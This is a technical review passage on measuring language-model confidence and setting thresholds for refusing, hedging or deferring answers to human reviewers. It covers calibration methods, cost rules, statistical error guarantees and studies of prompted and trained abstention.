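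Ten samples give a coarse score. An answer the model gives in 80% of runs will appear in all ten samples about 11% of the time, and an answer it gives in 95% of runs will do so about 60% of the time. When both do, they score 1.0 and no threshold can separate them. More samples reduce the problem but require more compute. Tian and colleagues found that using 20 samples instead of ten did not meaningfully improve calibration for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

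Miscalibration also affects sampling, since a tuned model may give the same wrong answer almost every time. With an open-weight model, the developer can correct the token probabilities before sampling. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fitting a single temperature for this correction consistently improved the calibration of scores based on whether sampled answers agree in meaning.

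### Asking the model for its confidence

Stated confidence needs no logprobs and takes only a few extra tokens. Much of the case for it comes from a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, who asked models for an answer and the probability that it was right. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and its answer was the guess it rated most probable. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4 on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions built around misconceptions.

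| Dataset | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues describe the sampled figures as the model's own probabilities, but estimated them from ten samples because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models. The study is therefore good evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates from a small sample, but weaker evidence about how it compares with token probabilities.

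Studies from 2026 that read the probabilities directly are less favourable. Several use P(True), the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.510, barely better than chance, while P(True) reached 0.673. The ECE of P(True) was 0.161, only slightly better than the 0.170 for stated confidence. Comparing the answer with four plausible alternatives and rescaling the results reduced the ECE to 0.065.

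Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a larger gap in calibration. When six tuned models judged their own answers to MMLU questions, the average ECE was 0.288 for P(True), 0.608 for a stated percentage and 0.501 for a choice of phrases from "very low" to "very high". These figures are high partly because the models rated all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60. A deferral system rates only the answer it plans to give, so its calibration error would normally be smaller.

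Other comparisons are mixed. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions about little-known facts. Token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence (0.443 against 0.533), but stated confidence was better at catching errors. When each score was used to select 45% of the questions to answer, 60% of the answers were wrong with token probabilities and 57% with stated confidence.

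The prompt experiment by Kim and Kang helps explain such conflicts. Stated confidence for the same answers had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probabilities measured after a bare question but worse than those measured after the original prompt. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, so a developer should compare the two scores under the deployed prompt.

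### Presenting the answer as the user's

The bias toward a model's own replies affects stated confidence as well as P(True). Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, depending on how the model gave its confidence. The total fell to between 135% and 243% when the same options appeared in the user's message.

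This suggests a simple fix. After the model has answered, the system starts a new conversation, puts the question and the answer in the user's message, and asks whether the answer is correct.

| Average ECE on MMLU | Answer shown as the model's | Answer shown as the user's | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Stated in words | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

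The effect on P(True) varied widely. ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.214 to 0.212 for Qwen3 4B. The same bias appeared on arithmetic problems and on questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. Lower confidence on every answer would improve calibration without catching more errors, so the developer should check AUROC before adding a second request for each answer.

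### Training a correctness probe

A model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, may hold information about correctness that its output does not reveal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found perpendicular directions in the activations for calibration and stated confidence. If so, a model can state 95% confidence while its activations indicate a likely error.

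A probe is a small classifier that reads this information. The developer runs the model on labelled questions and saves the activations h from one layer at the last token of each answer. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict which answers were right:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

The developer repeats this for several layers, keeps the probe with the best AUROC on held-out questions, and tests it on a further set. Since h often contains thousands of numbers, a probe fitted to a few hundred answers can overfit unless the fit penalises large weights. Running the probe adds almost no computation per answer. Unlike temperature scaling, the probe can change the ranking of answers, because it uses information that the original score lacks.

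### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Access needed | Main cost | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Logprobs and labels | A few hundred labelled cases | Calibration | Ranking stays the same or nearly so |
| Temperature per token | Hidden states and training text | Training a small layer | Calibration, sometimes on new tasks | Ranking may get worse |
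| Base model as calibrator | Probabilities from both models; Dual-Align also needs their layers | Running a second model during fitting | Calibration without labels | Ranking stays nearly the same |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Weights and labels | A training run | Calibration and some accuracy | Tested only on multiple choice |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration or ranking reward | Weights and answers that software can check | A larger training run | Stated confidence, or the probabilities of fixed options | Token probabilities of free text |
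| Repeated sampling | Text only | About ten extra answers per question | Covers differences in wording and reasoning | Errors that the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra tokens | Gives a score when logprobs are missing | Often overconfident, with uneven ranking |
| P(True), with the answer shown as the user's | Logprobs for one token | A second request | Less bias toward the model's own answers | Some overconfidence |
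| Correctness probe | Activations and labels | Labelled cases and a small classifier | Can improve ranking | Needs retesting on each new task |

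## Setting the threshold for deferral

Once a score ranks answers usefully, the developer has to choose the threshold below which the system defers. The developer can weigh the harm from errors against the resources that reviews take, set a target error rate, or limit deferrals to the number of cases that reviewers can handle. These methods often lead to very different thresholds.

### Weighing an error against a review

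Chow derived the cost rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject doubtful cases. If an answer has a probability r of being wrong and a wrong answer costs L, answering costs rL on average. If a review costs c and always finds the right answer, the system should defer when:

rL > c

Suppose a wrong answer costs 50 and a review costs 4. The system should defer when the chance of error is above 4/50, or 8%, so it should defer when confidence is below 92%.

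Reviewers make mistakes too. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of a review. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, and a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the model's, the rule becomes:

r > c/L + e

If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, the expected cost of a review is 4 + 0.03 × 50 = 5.5, and the threshold rises to 11%. The reviewer's error rate, e, should be measured on deferred cases, which are likely to be harder than average. If the reviewer gets 20% of those wrong, the system should defer only when the model's estimated probability of error is above 28%.

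Some errors do more harm than others. Yu and colleagues studied a classifier, not a language model, that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33%. A language model that screens messages for fraud would also need a separate threshold for each label.

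A threshold as strict as 1% is hard to apply. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk of error from several signals, and it ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). Its average loss was still higher, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The model had only 1,195 labelled days from which to learn when the risk of error reaches 1%.

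### What overconfidence does to the rule

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the cost rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. If the system answers whenever the probability is above 0.8, it treats 0.88 and 0.96 alike.

Overconfidence does harm when it moves answers across the threshold. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. Their apparent chance of error is 5%, below the 8% threshold, so the system never defers them. The model's confidence implies an average cost of 2.5 per answer, but the true average is 10. With 1,000 such answers a day, errors cost 10,000, while reviewing every answer would cost 4,000.

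Underconfidence instead leads to unnecessary reviews. Deferring an answer that is actually correct 99% of the time spends 4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A developer can correct the probabilities before applying the rule, or try several thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one that costs least. Zellinger and Thomson (2024) corrected the probabilities in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*. They found that Platt scaling works poorly on raw token probabilities because most of them cluster near 1, so they first replaced each probability p with ln(1/(1 − p)). This spreads out the high values, turning 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9.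 With only 50 or 100 labelled examples, this method had half the calibration error of ordinary Platt scaling. Their system rejects a question if the corrected probability is below a lower threshold, answers it if the probability is above a higher one, and otherwise passes it to a larger model.

### Pricing errors in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors* (AAMAS 2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues chose thresholds for content moderation based on cost. They tested nine models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of them on 1,680 English texts. Each model replied with a single digit meaning "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", so the probabilities at that one position covered all four possible answers.

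A small classifier then estimated the chance that the decision was right. Its inputs were the top token's probability, the top-two margin, the entropy, the model's stated confidence and whether the model had chosen an inconclusive answer. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. They tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost. The table gives reported costs for four models on the texts, with the number of escalated cases in brackets.

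| Model | Trust every decision | Best single score | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $127 | $132 (331) | $38 (148) |
| GPT-4o | $127 | $74 (275) | $51 (151) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $127 | $74 (248) | $41 (162) |
| Qwen3 14B | $127 | $98 (84) | $56 (205) |

Across the seven models, the classifier's reported cost on the texts was 29% to 71% lower than that of the best single score. On the videos, it was no lower for the three open-weight models and 3% to 44% lower for the other six.

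These figures overstate the savings because the cost formula leaves each caught error out of the total and then also subtracts its cost. At a ratio of 0.64, reviews save money only if more than 64% of the escalated cases are errors. For GPT-4o mini, the reported cost implies that the classifier caught about 95 errors in 148 reviews, or about 64%. Actual spending on reviews and missed errors would therefore be about $127, the same as the cost of trusting every decision. By the same calculation, the other six models would cost more with escalation than without it.

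The classifier is still much better than a single score, with which GPT-4o mini's actual spending would be about $229. But the double counting halves the chance of error at which a review seems worthwhile, from 64% to 32%, so the system escalates too often. A developer should check any cost formula against the total the business pays for reviews and errors.

### Starting from an error target or from capacity

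Many organisations can't put a price on an error, so they may instead set a maximum error rate for the answers the system releases, or limit deferrals to the number their reviewers can handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best policy has the same form under either limit as it does when errors have a known price. The system answers when the chance of error is below a threshold and defers when it is above. Only the threshold differs, so a developer can change it and keep the same score.

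The cut-offs can differ widely. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day and its reviewers can handle 200. The system accurately estimates the chance of error as 1% for 6,000 cases, 5% for 2,500, 15% for 1,000 and 40% for 500. The table uses the earlier costs of 50 for an error and 4 for a review, and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Cases deferred | Errors released | Error rate among answers | Daily cost |
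|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 535 | 5.4% | 26,750 |
| Fill the 200 review slots | 200 | 455 | 4.6% | 23,550 |
| Defer above 8% risk | 1,500 | 185 | 2.2% | 15,250 |
| Keep errors to 2% of answers | 2,000 | 160 | 2.0% | 16,000 |

The cost rule requires more than seven times as many reviews as the 200 available, and the 2% target requires ten times as many. No threshold can meet that target with the current reviewers, so the organisation has to hire more, accept more errors or leave some unreviewed cases unanswered. The table can also be used to work out how much each extra review saves. Reviewing a case with a 40% risk costs 4 and prevents an expected loss of 20, so it saves 16. Once reviewers have covered all 500 of those cases, the next review saves only 3.5.

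A target error rate is also different from a cut-off for individual answers. The system in the example answers 2,000 cases that each have a 5% chance of error and still meets its 2% target overall, because the safer answers bring down the average.

When reviewers can check only some outputs, they should see the ones where review prevents the greatest loss, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. A 10% chance of an error costing 500 should be reviewed before a 40% chance of one costing 20. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by whether a reviewer can fix the problem, as well as by risk, impact and cost. When 20% of outputs could be reviewed, this ranking left nearly the same exposure to wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act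 on.

A fixed threshold also sends a different number of cases to review each day. If reviewers can handle 200 cases a day and the threshold defers 200 on average, it will defer more than they can handle on nearly half of all days. To stay within capacity on 95% of days, the average should be about 178, or lower if difficult cases arrive in bursts. In one fraud dataset in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), reviewers received 46% of cases on average, within a limit of 50%, but the workload exceeded that limit in 41% of the periods measured.

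Capacity depends on how well reviewers work under load. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends plotting daily workload against reviewers' error rates and setting the daily limit below the point where errors begin to rise. Auditors can then insert known errors into the queue to check that reviewers still catch them.

### How many labelled cases a claim needs

The simplest way to meet a target error rate is to take the lowest threshold that reaches the target on labelled validation data, as Luo and colleagues did when testing their selective-prediction models. This doesn't account for sampling variation, so a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on the next.

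Suppose a developer wants to claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the developer needs about 300 accepted answers with no errors. Each error found increases the number of answers needed.

| Errors found | Accepted answers needed to claim under 1% | Accepted answers needed to claim under 5% |
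|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

Only accepted answers count towards the check, so if the system answers 40% of cases, getting 299 accepted answers takes about 750 labelled cases. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would usually fail the check, because it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 answers.

Trying several thresholds adds to the problem, because each is another chance to pass by luck. A cautious remedy is to divide the permitted 5% risk of a false claim among them. With 20 thresholds, each is allowed a risk of 0.25%, and the number of error-free answers needed rises from 299 to 597.

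### From a score to a guarantee

Conformal methods turn a heuristic score into a guarantee by comparing a new case with labelled ones. The standard version returns a set of possible answers. The developer first scores how unusual the right answer is under the model in each of, say, 99 labelled cases. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores. A set containing every candidate that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99 labelled scores will therefore include the right answer 90% of the time.

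Deferral requires a guarantee about the error rate among the answers the system releases. A set that contains the right answer in 90% of all cases doesn't provide one. Suppose the system answers only when the set contains a single option, which happens in half of all cases. The 10% of cases where the set misses the right answer could all fall in that half, and 20% of the released answers would then be wrong.

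Extending the standard proof is difficult because the error rate among accepted answers can move either way as the threshold loosens. Admitting a wrong answer raises it and admitting a right one lowers it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gets around this with a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, give one for a limited number of cases, using a confidence bound:

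1. Run the model on labelled calibration cases, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers m and the errors among them w.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest rate at which w or fewer errors would still occur with a probability of at least δ, usually 5%.
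4. Start with a strict threshold and loosen it while the bound stays within the target.
5. Fix the last threshold that passed, and use it on new cases.

Statistical software can compute the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w. With no errors, the bound equals 1 − δ^(1/m), which gives the figure of 299 above. The Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the measured error rate, is simpler but usually looser. The table applies both bounds to an invented calibration set of 1,000 cases with a target of 10%.

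| Accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 500 | 35 | 7.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| 800 | 80 | 10.0% | 11.9% | 14.3% |

A developer who looked only at the measured rate would accept 800 cases. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, the developer would accept 500. None of the four thresholds passes under the Hoeffding bound.

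If the developer tests the thresholds from strict to loose and stops at the first failure, the 5% doesn't have to be divided among them, provided the developer fixes the list before looking at the labels. The first threshold must accept enough answers, though, because with ten accepted answers and no errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is still 26%.

### Error rates achieved by two methods

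Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a similar procedure, CIC, on seven open-weight models. They used semantic entropy as the score and took questions from CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) and TriviaQA. In each of 100 runs, they fitted the threshold on a random half of the questions and measured errors on the other half. The table gives TriviaQA results with the Clopper–Pearson bound. At the 5% target, the error rates and shares of questions answered cover only the runs that found a threshold.

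| Model | Errors with no deferral | 10% target: errors | 10% target: answered | 5% target: errors | 5% target: answered | 5% target: runs with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 52% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 8.6% | 57% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 94% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 8.8% | 100% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |

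At the 10% target, average error rates stayed between 7.1% and 9.2% for every model on both datasets. The 5% target was harder to meet. On CommonsenseQA, only 14 of 100 runs with Vicuna 13B produced a threshold, and the error rate at those thresholds averaged 5.5%. The guarantee allows thresholds that exceed the target error rate in up to 5% of all runs, which can be a large share of the runs that produce a threshold when few do.

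The proof applies to a stricter procedure than the one tested. The procedure in the proof divides the 5% among a fixed list of thresholds, while the published algorithm tests each threshold at the full 5% and continues after one fails. A developer who needs the guarantee should either divide the 5% or stop at the first failure.

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (November 2026) present SC-LEC, which uses scores based on token probabilities. They first show that an earlier method, LEC, can exceed its target error rate. LEC chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of calibration errors is at least one below the permitted number. In a constructed example with 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, they calculate that LEC's true error rate is 20.8%.

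SC-LEC first uses separate labelled data to find a strict threshold that produces fewer errors than allowed. It then loosens the threshold, admitting only as many more calibration cases as would keep errors within the limit even if every newly admitted answer were wrong. The table gives the range over four Qwen models with a target of 20%.

| Dataset | LEC: answered | LEC: errors | SC-LEC: answered | SC-LEC: errors |
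|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 95–100% | 16.0–20.0% | 61–78% | 7.8–8.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 100% | 4.7–10.4% | 93–100% | 4.7–8.3% |
| TriviaQA | 35–64% | 19.9–20.2% | 0.4–39% | 9.1–12.2% |

SC-LEC stays well within the target but defers many answers that the target would have allowed. Learn then Test, the older approach on which COIN builds, let the model answer more questions than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee also holds with high probability for the particular threshold a developer deploys, whereas SC-LEC's holds only on average over the thresholds that different calibration sets would produce. Learn then Test's confidence-bound procedure is therefore the better default.

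### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees assume that future cases and calibration cases are drawn at random from the same pool. A new product, a different group of users or an edited prompt can break this assumption. The river classifier was wrong on about 7% of days at its original site and on 34% to 83% at ten other stations. The guarantees also cover only errors as the labels define them. Dong and Shinnou, for example, labelled TriviaQA answers by their similarity to a reference answer.

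Like calibration, the guarantee holds on average. Under a 5% bound, an individual answer can still have more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and the error rate for some groups of users can be much higher.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) compared a single deferral threshold with language-specific ones in the automatic labelling of text in African languages. The single threshold deferred 9.5% of Somali news articles, but reaching 90% reliability in Somali required deferring 42.9%. It also let the system label 16.8% of tweets in Tigrinya, a language absent from the system's training data. Only 37.6% of those labels were right, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. A separate threshold, fitted on a few hundred Tigrinya examples, deferred 95% of the tweets.

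## Refusing, hedging or handing over to a person

A threshold identifies the cases that a system should not simply answer. The system then has to refuse, hedge or hand the case to a person, and the signal must meet different requirements for each action.

| Action | What the signal must do | When it can fire | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Rank answers by their chance of being wrong | Before the first token or after the full answer | A statement that the system can't answer reliably |
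| Hedging | Locate the doubtful claim and show whether the alternatives differ in meaning | During the answer, one sentence at a time, or afterwards | An answer with the doubtful part marked |
| Escalation | Find cases that the reviewer or larger model would get right and this model would not | Usually after a draft answer | A delay, then an answer from someone or something else |

Many chat products show each token as the model produces it, so users can read an answer before the system has finished checking it. If the system needs to be able to refuse based on that check, it has to hold the text back until the check is complete.

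Developers can build the trigger in two ways. They can have software outside the model read the probabilities, compare a score with the threshold and replace or qualify the answer, or they can instruct or train the model to write "I don't know" itself. The second method works without logprobs and may draw on information that the output probabilities leave out, but the developer can't set the threshold directly.

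### Confidence and the choice to refuse

Letting a model decide when to refuse makes sense only if its refusals depend on its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They had GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability of its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

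GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its earlier confidence was low. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect on abstention of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant reference material. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

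The refusals were poorly targeted, though. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On separate questions from the same dataset, the recorded probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for the test questions, using an outside threshold to select the 43.4% with the highest probabilities would have given an accuracy of at least 81%, because any more errors among them would have put the AUROC below 0.90. The prompt may have encouraged needless refusals, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one.

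To test whether confidence has a causal effect on refusals, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly favoured one, then calculated the difference between the two sets' average activations. On new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time with its activations unchanged, 7.0% when they added this difference, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

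This is good evidence that the internal difference controls refusal, but weaker evidence that it represents only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the difference may also reflect a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence. Their estimate that shifts in confidence explain two-thirds of the effect has the same weakness, because they counted a lower probability of abstaining as higher confidence. The changes also had little effect on accuracy. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered when it answered a third of them, and on 53.7% when it answered 93%.

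In a final experiment, the prompt told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated percentage. Raising the percentage made the models abstain more often, but the stated percentage did not match the confidence level at which they began to abstain. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the same instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A developer who relies on such an instruction would need to test its wording on each model.

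### Why models answer anyway

Models also answer questions that have no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary facts. For each question, they calculated a margin just before the first token of the reply:

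Δ = z_commit − z_abstain

The margin is z_commit − z_abstain, where z_abstain is the highest logit of any token that typically begins a refusal and z_commit is the highest logit of any other token. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as the most likely refusing token. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. A developer can calculate the same margin from an API's logprobs if a refusing token appears in the list of candidates.

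The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. It therefore carried some information about when the models should refuse, but not always enough to make them refuse.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between positions, and to each processing block between the attention layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate open or closed. The gates that still did not fully open or close marked the parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. The parts that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour refusal tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the effect of the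 earlier ones.

Amplifying the refusal parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised the share of answerable questions that they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%, much as moving a threshold would. A small classifier using each part's contribution did better, cutting refusals of answerable questions to 12.7%. This comparison favours the classifier because its threshold was fitted to labelled data, while the margin's cut-off was fixed at zero. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.78 for the margin and 0.86 for the classifier.

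The study covers only unanswerable questions. A wrong answer to an answerable question, such as a mistaken birthday, may have a different cause.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. The four frontier models they tested abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

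*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined whether such refusals depend on the threshold or only on the prompt's wording. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Half the prompts stated only the rule, and half added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

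| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points wherever the prompt stated a rule, while the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, a stricter threshold led to slightly fewer refusals. On average, a model refused at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of the questions. A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its confidence would never do this.

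Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased these rates by at most 3.4 percentage points. The limited room for rates above 90% to rise further therefore does not explain the result.

Not knowing their own confidence doesn't fully explain why the models mostly ignore the confidence threshold for answering. Moon showed them an answer, stated its probability of being correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its refusals still barely changed with the threshold when it had to judge its own answers.

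Zong and colleagues designed a prompt, I-CALM, that asks for an answer with a confidence, announces the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The main version awards 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The table shows the error rate among answered PopQA questions, with the share answered in brackets.

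| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | I-CALM | Outside threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% (97%) | 22% (29%) | 36% (56%) | 32% (56%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% (100%) | 33% (70%) | 32% (71%) | 33% (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% (96%) | 12% (0.2%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (45%) |

I-CALM avoided the near-total refusal that the simple instruction caused in Llama. It did better than an external threshold for Llama, about equally well for Gemini and worse for GPT-5 mini, when the threshold was set so that the same share of questions was answered. Asking the model to state its confidence affects how often it answers, even if no software reads the stated value. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions.

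Under these points, answering earns more than abstaining, on average, only if the chance of being right is above 70%, so no more than 30% of the answers should be wrong. GPT-5 mini got 36% wrong. The size of the penalty had little effect. In a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 moved the break-even confidence from 70% to 99.4%, but the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%. At that reward, abstaining always earns more than a right answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. The announced points seem to encourage the model to abstain in general, but it doesn't seem to calculate a threshold from them.

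When a rule outside the model applies the threshold, raising it does reduce the share of questions answered. Moon applied the three thresholds to P(True), recalibrated with labels from the same questions, and the share answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%. However, the recalibration did not transfer reliably. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, the answers scored worse than refusing every question.

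Refusals in the model's own words can also be hard for software to detect. Without the added line that asks for a fixed phrase, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% effectively abstained without saying so there. A fixed phrase makes refusals easy to count, but asking for it also makes them much more common.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer who can change the weights can train the model to refuse. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three such training methods against thresholds applied outside the model. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Each trained model answers a fixed share of questions, so they set the threshold to let through the same share of answers.

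The strongest of the three methods was TruthRL, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Its error rate averaged 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the original models with a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL could have gained this lead by answering better or by choosing better which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with this formula:

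r(c) = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

where c is the share of questions answered, r(c) is the error rate among them and r₀ is the original model's error rate with no refusals. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

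Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it refuses 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong, and corrects 5 errors among the rest. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 15.7%. The formula gives the same result with G_ans = 5/70 and G_dis = 24/30.

Refusals were almost equally well placed under TruthRL and semantic entropy, with a G_dis of 84.3% and 84.6%, while a threshold on the average logprob scored only 59.5%. TruthRL's lead over semantic entropy therefore came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and used an external correctness probe to decide when to refuse. At the same coverage, this gave an average error rate of 26.0%, slightly below TruthRL's and 8 and 9 points below those of the other two training methods.

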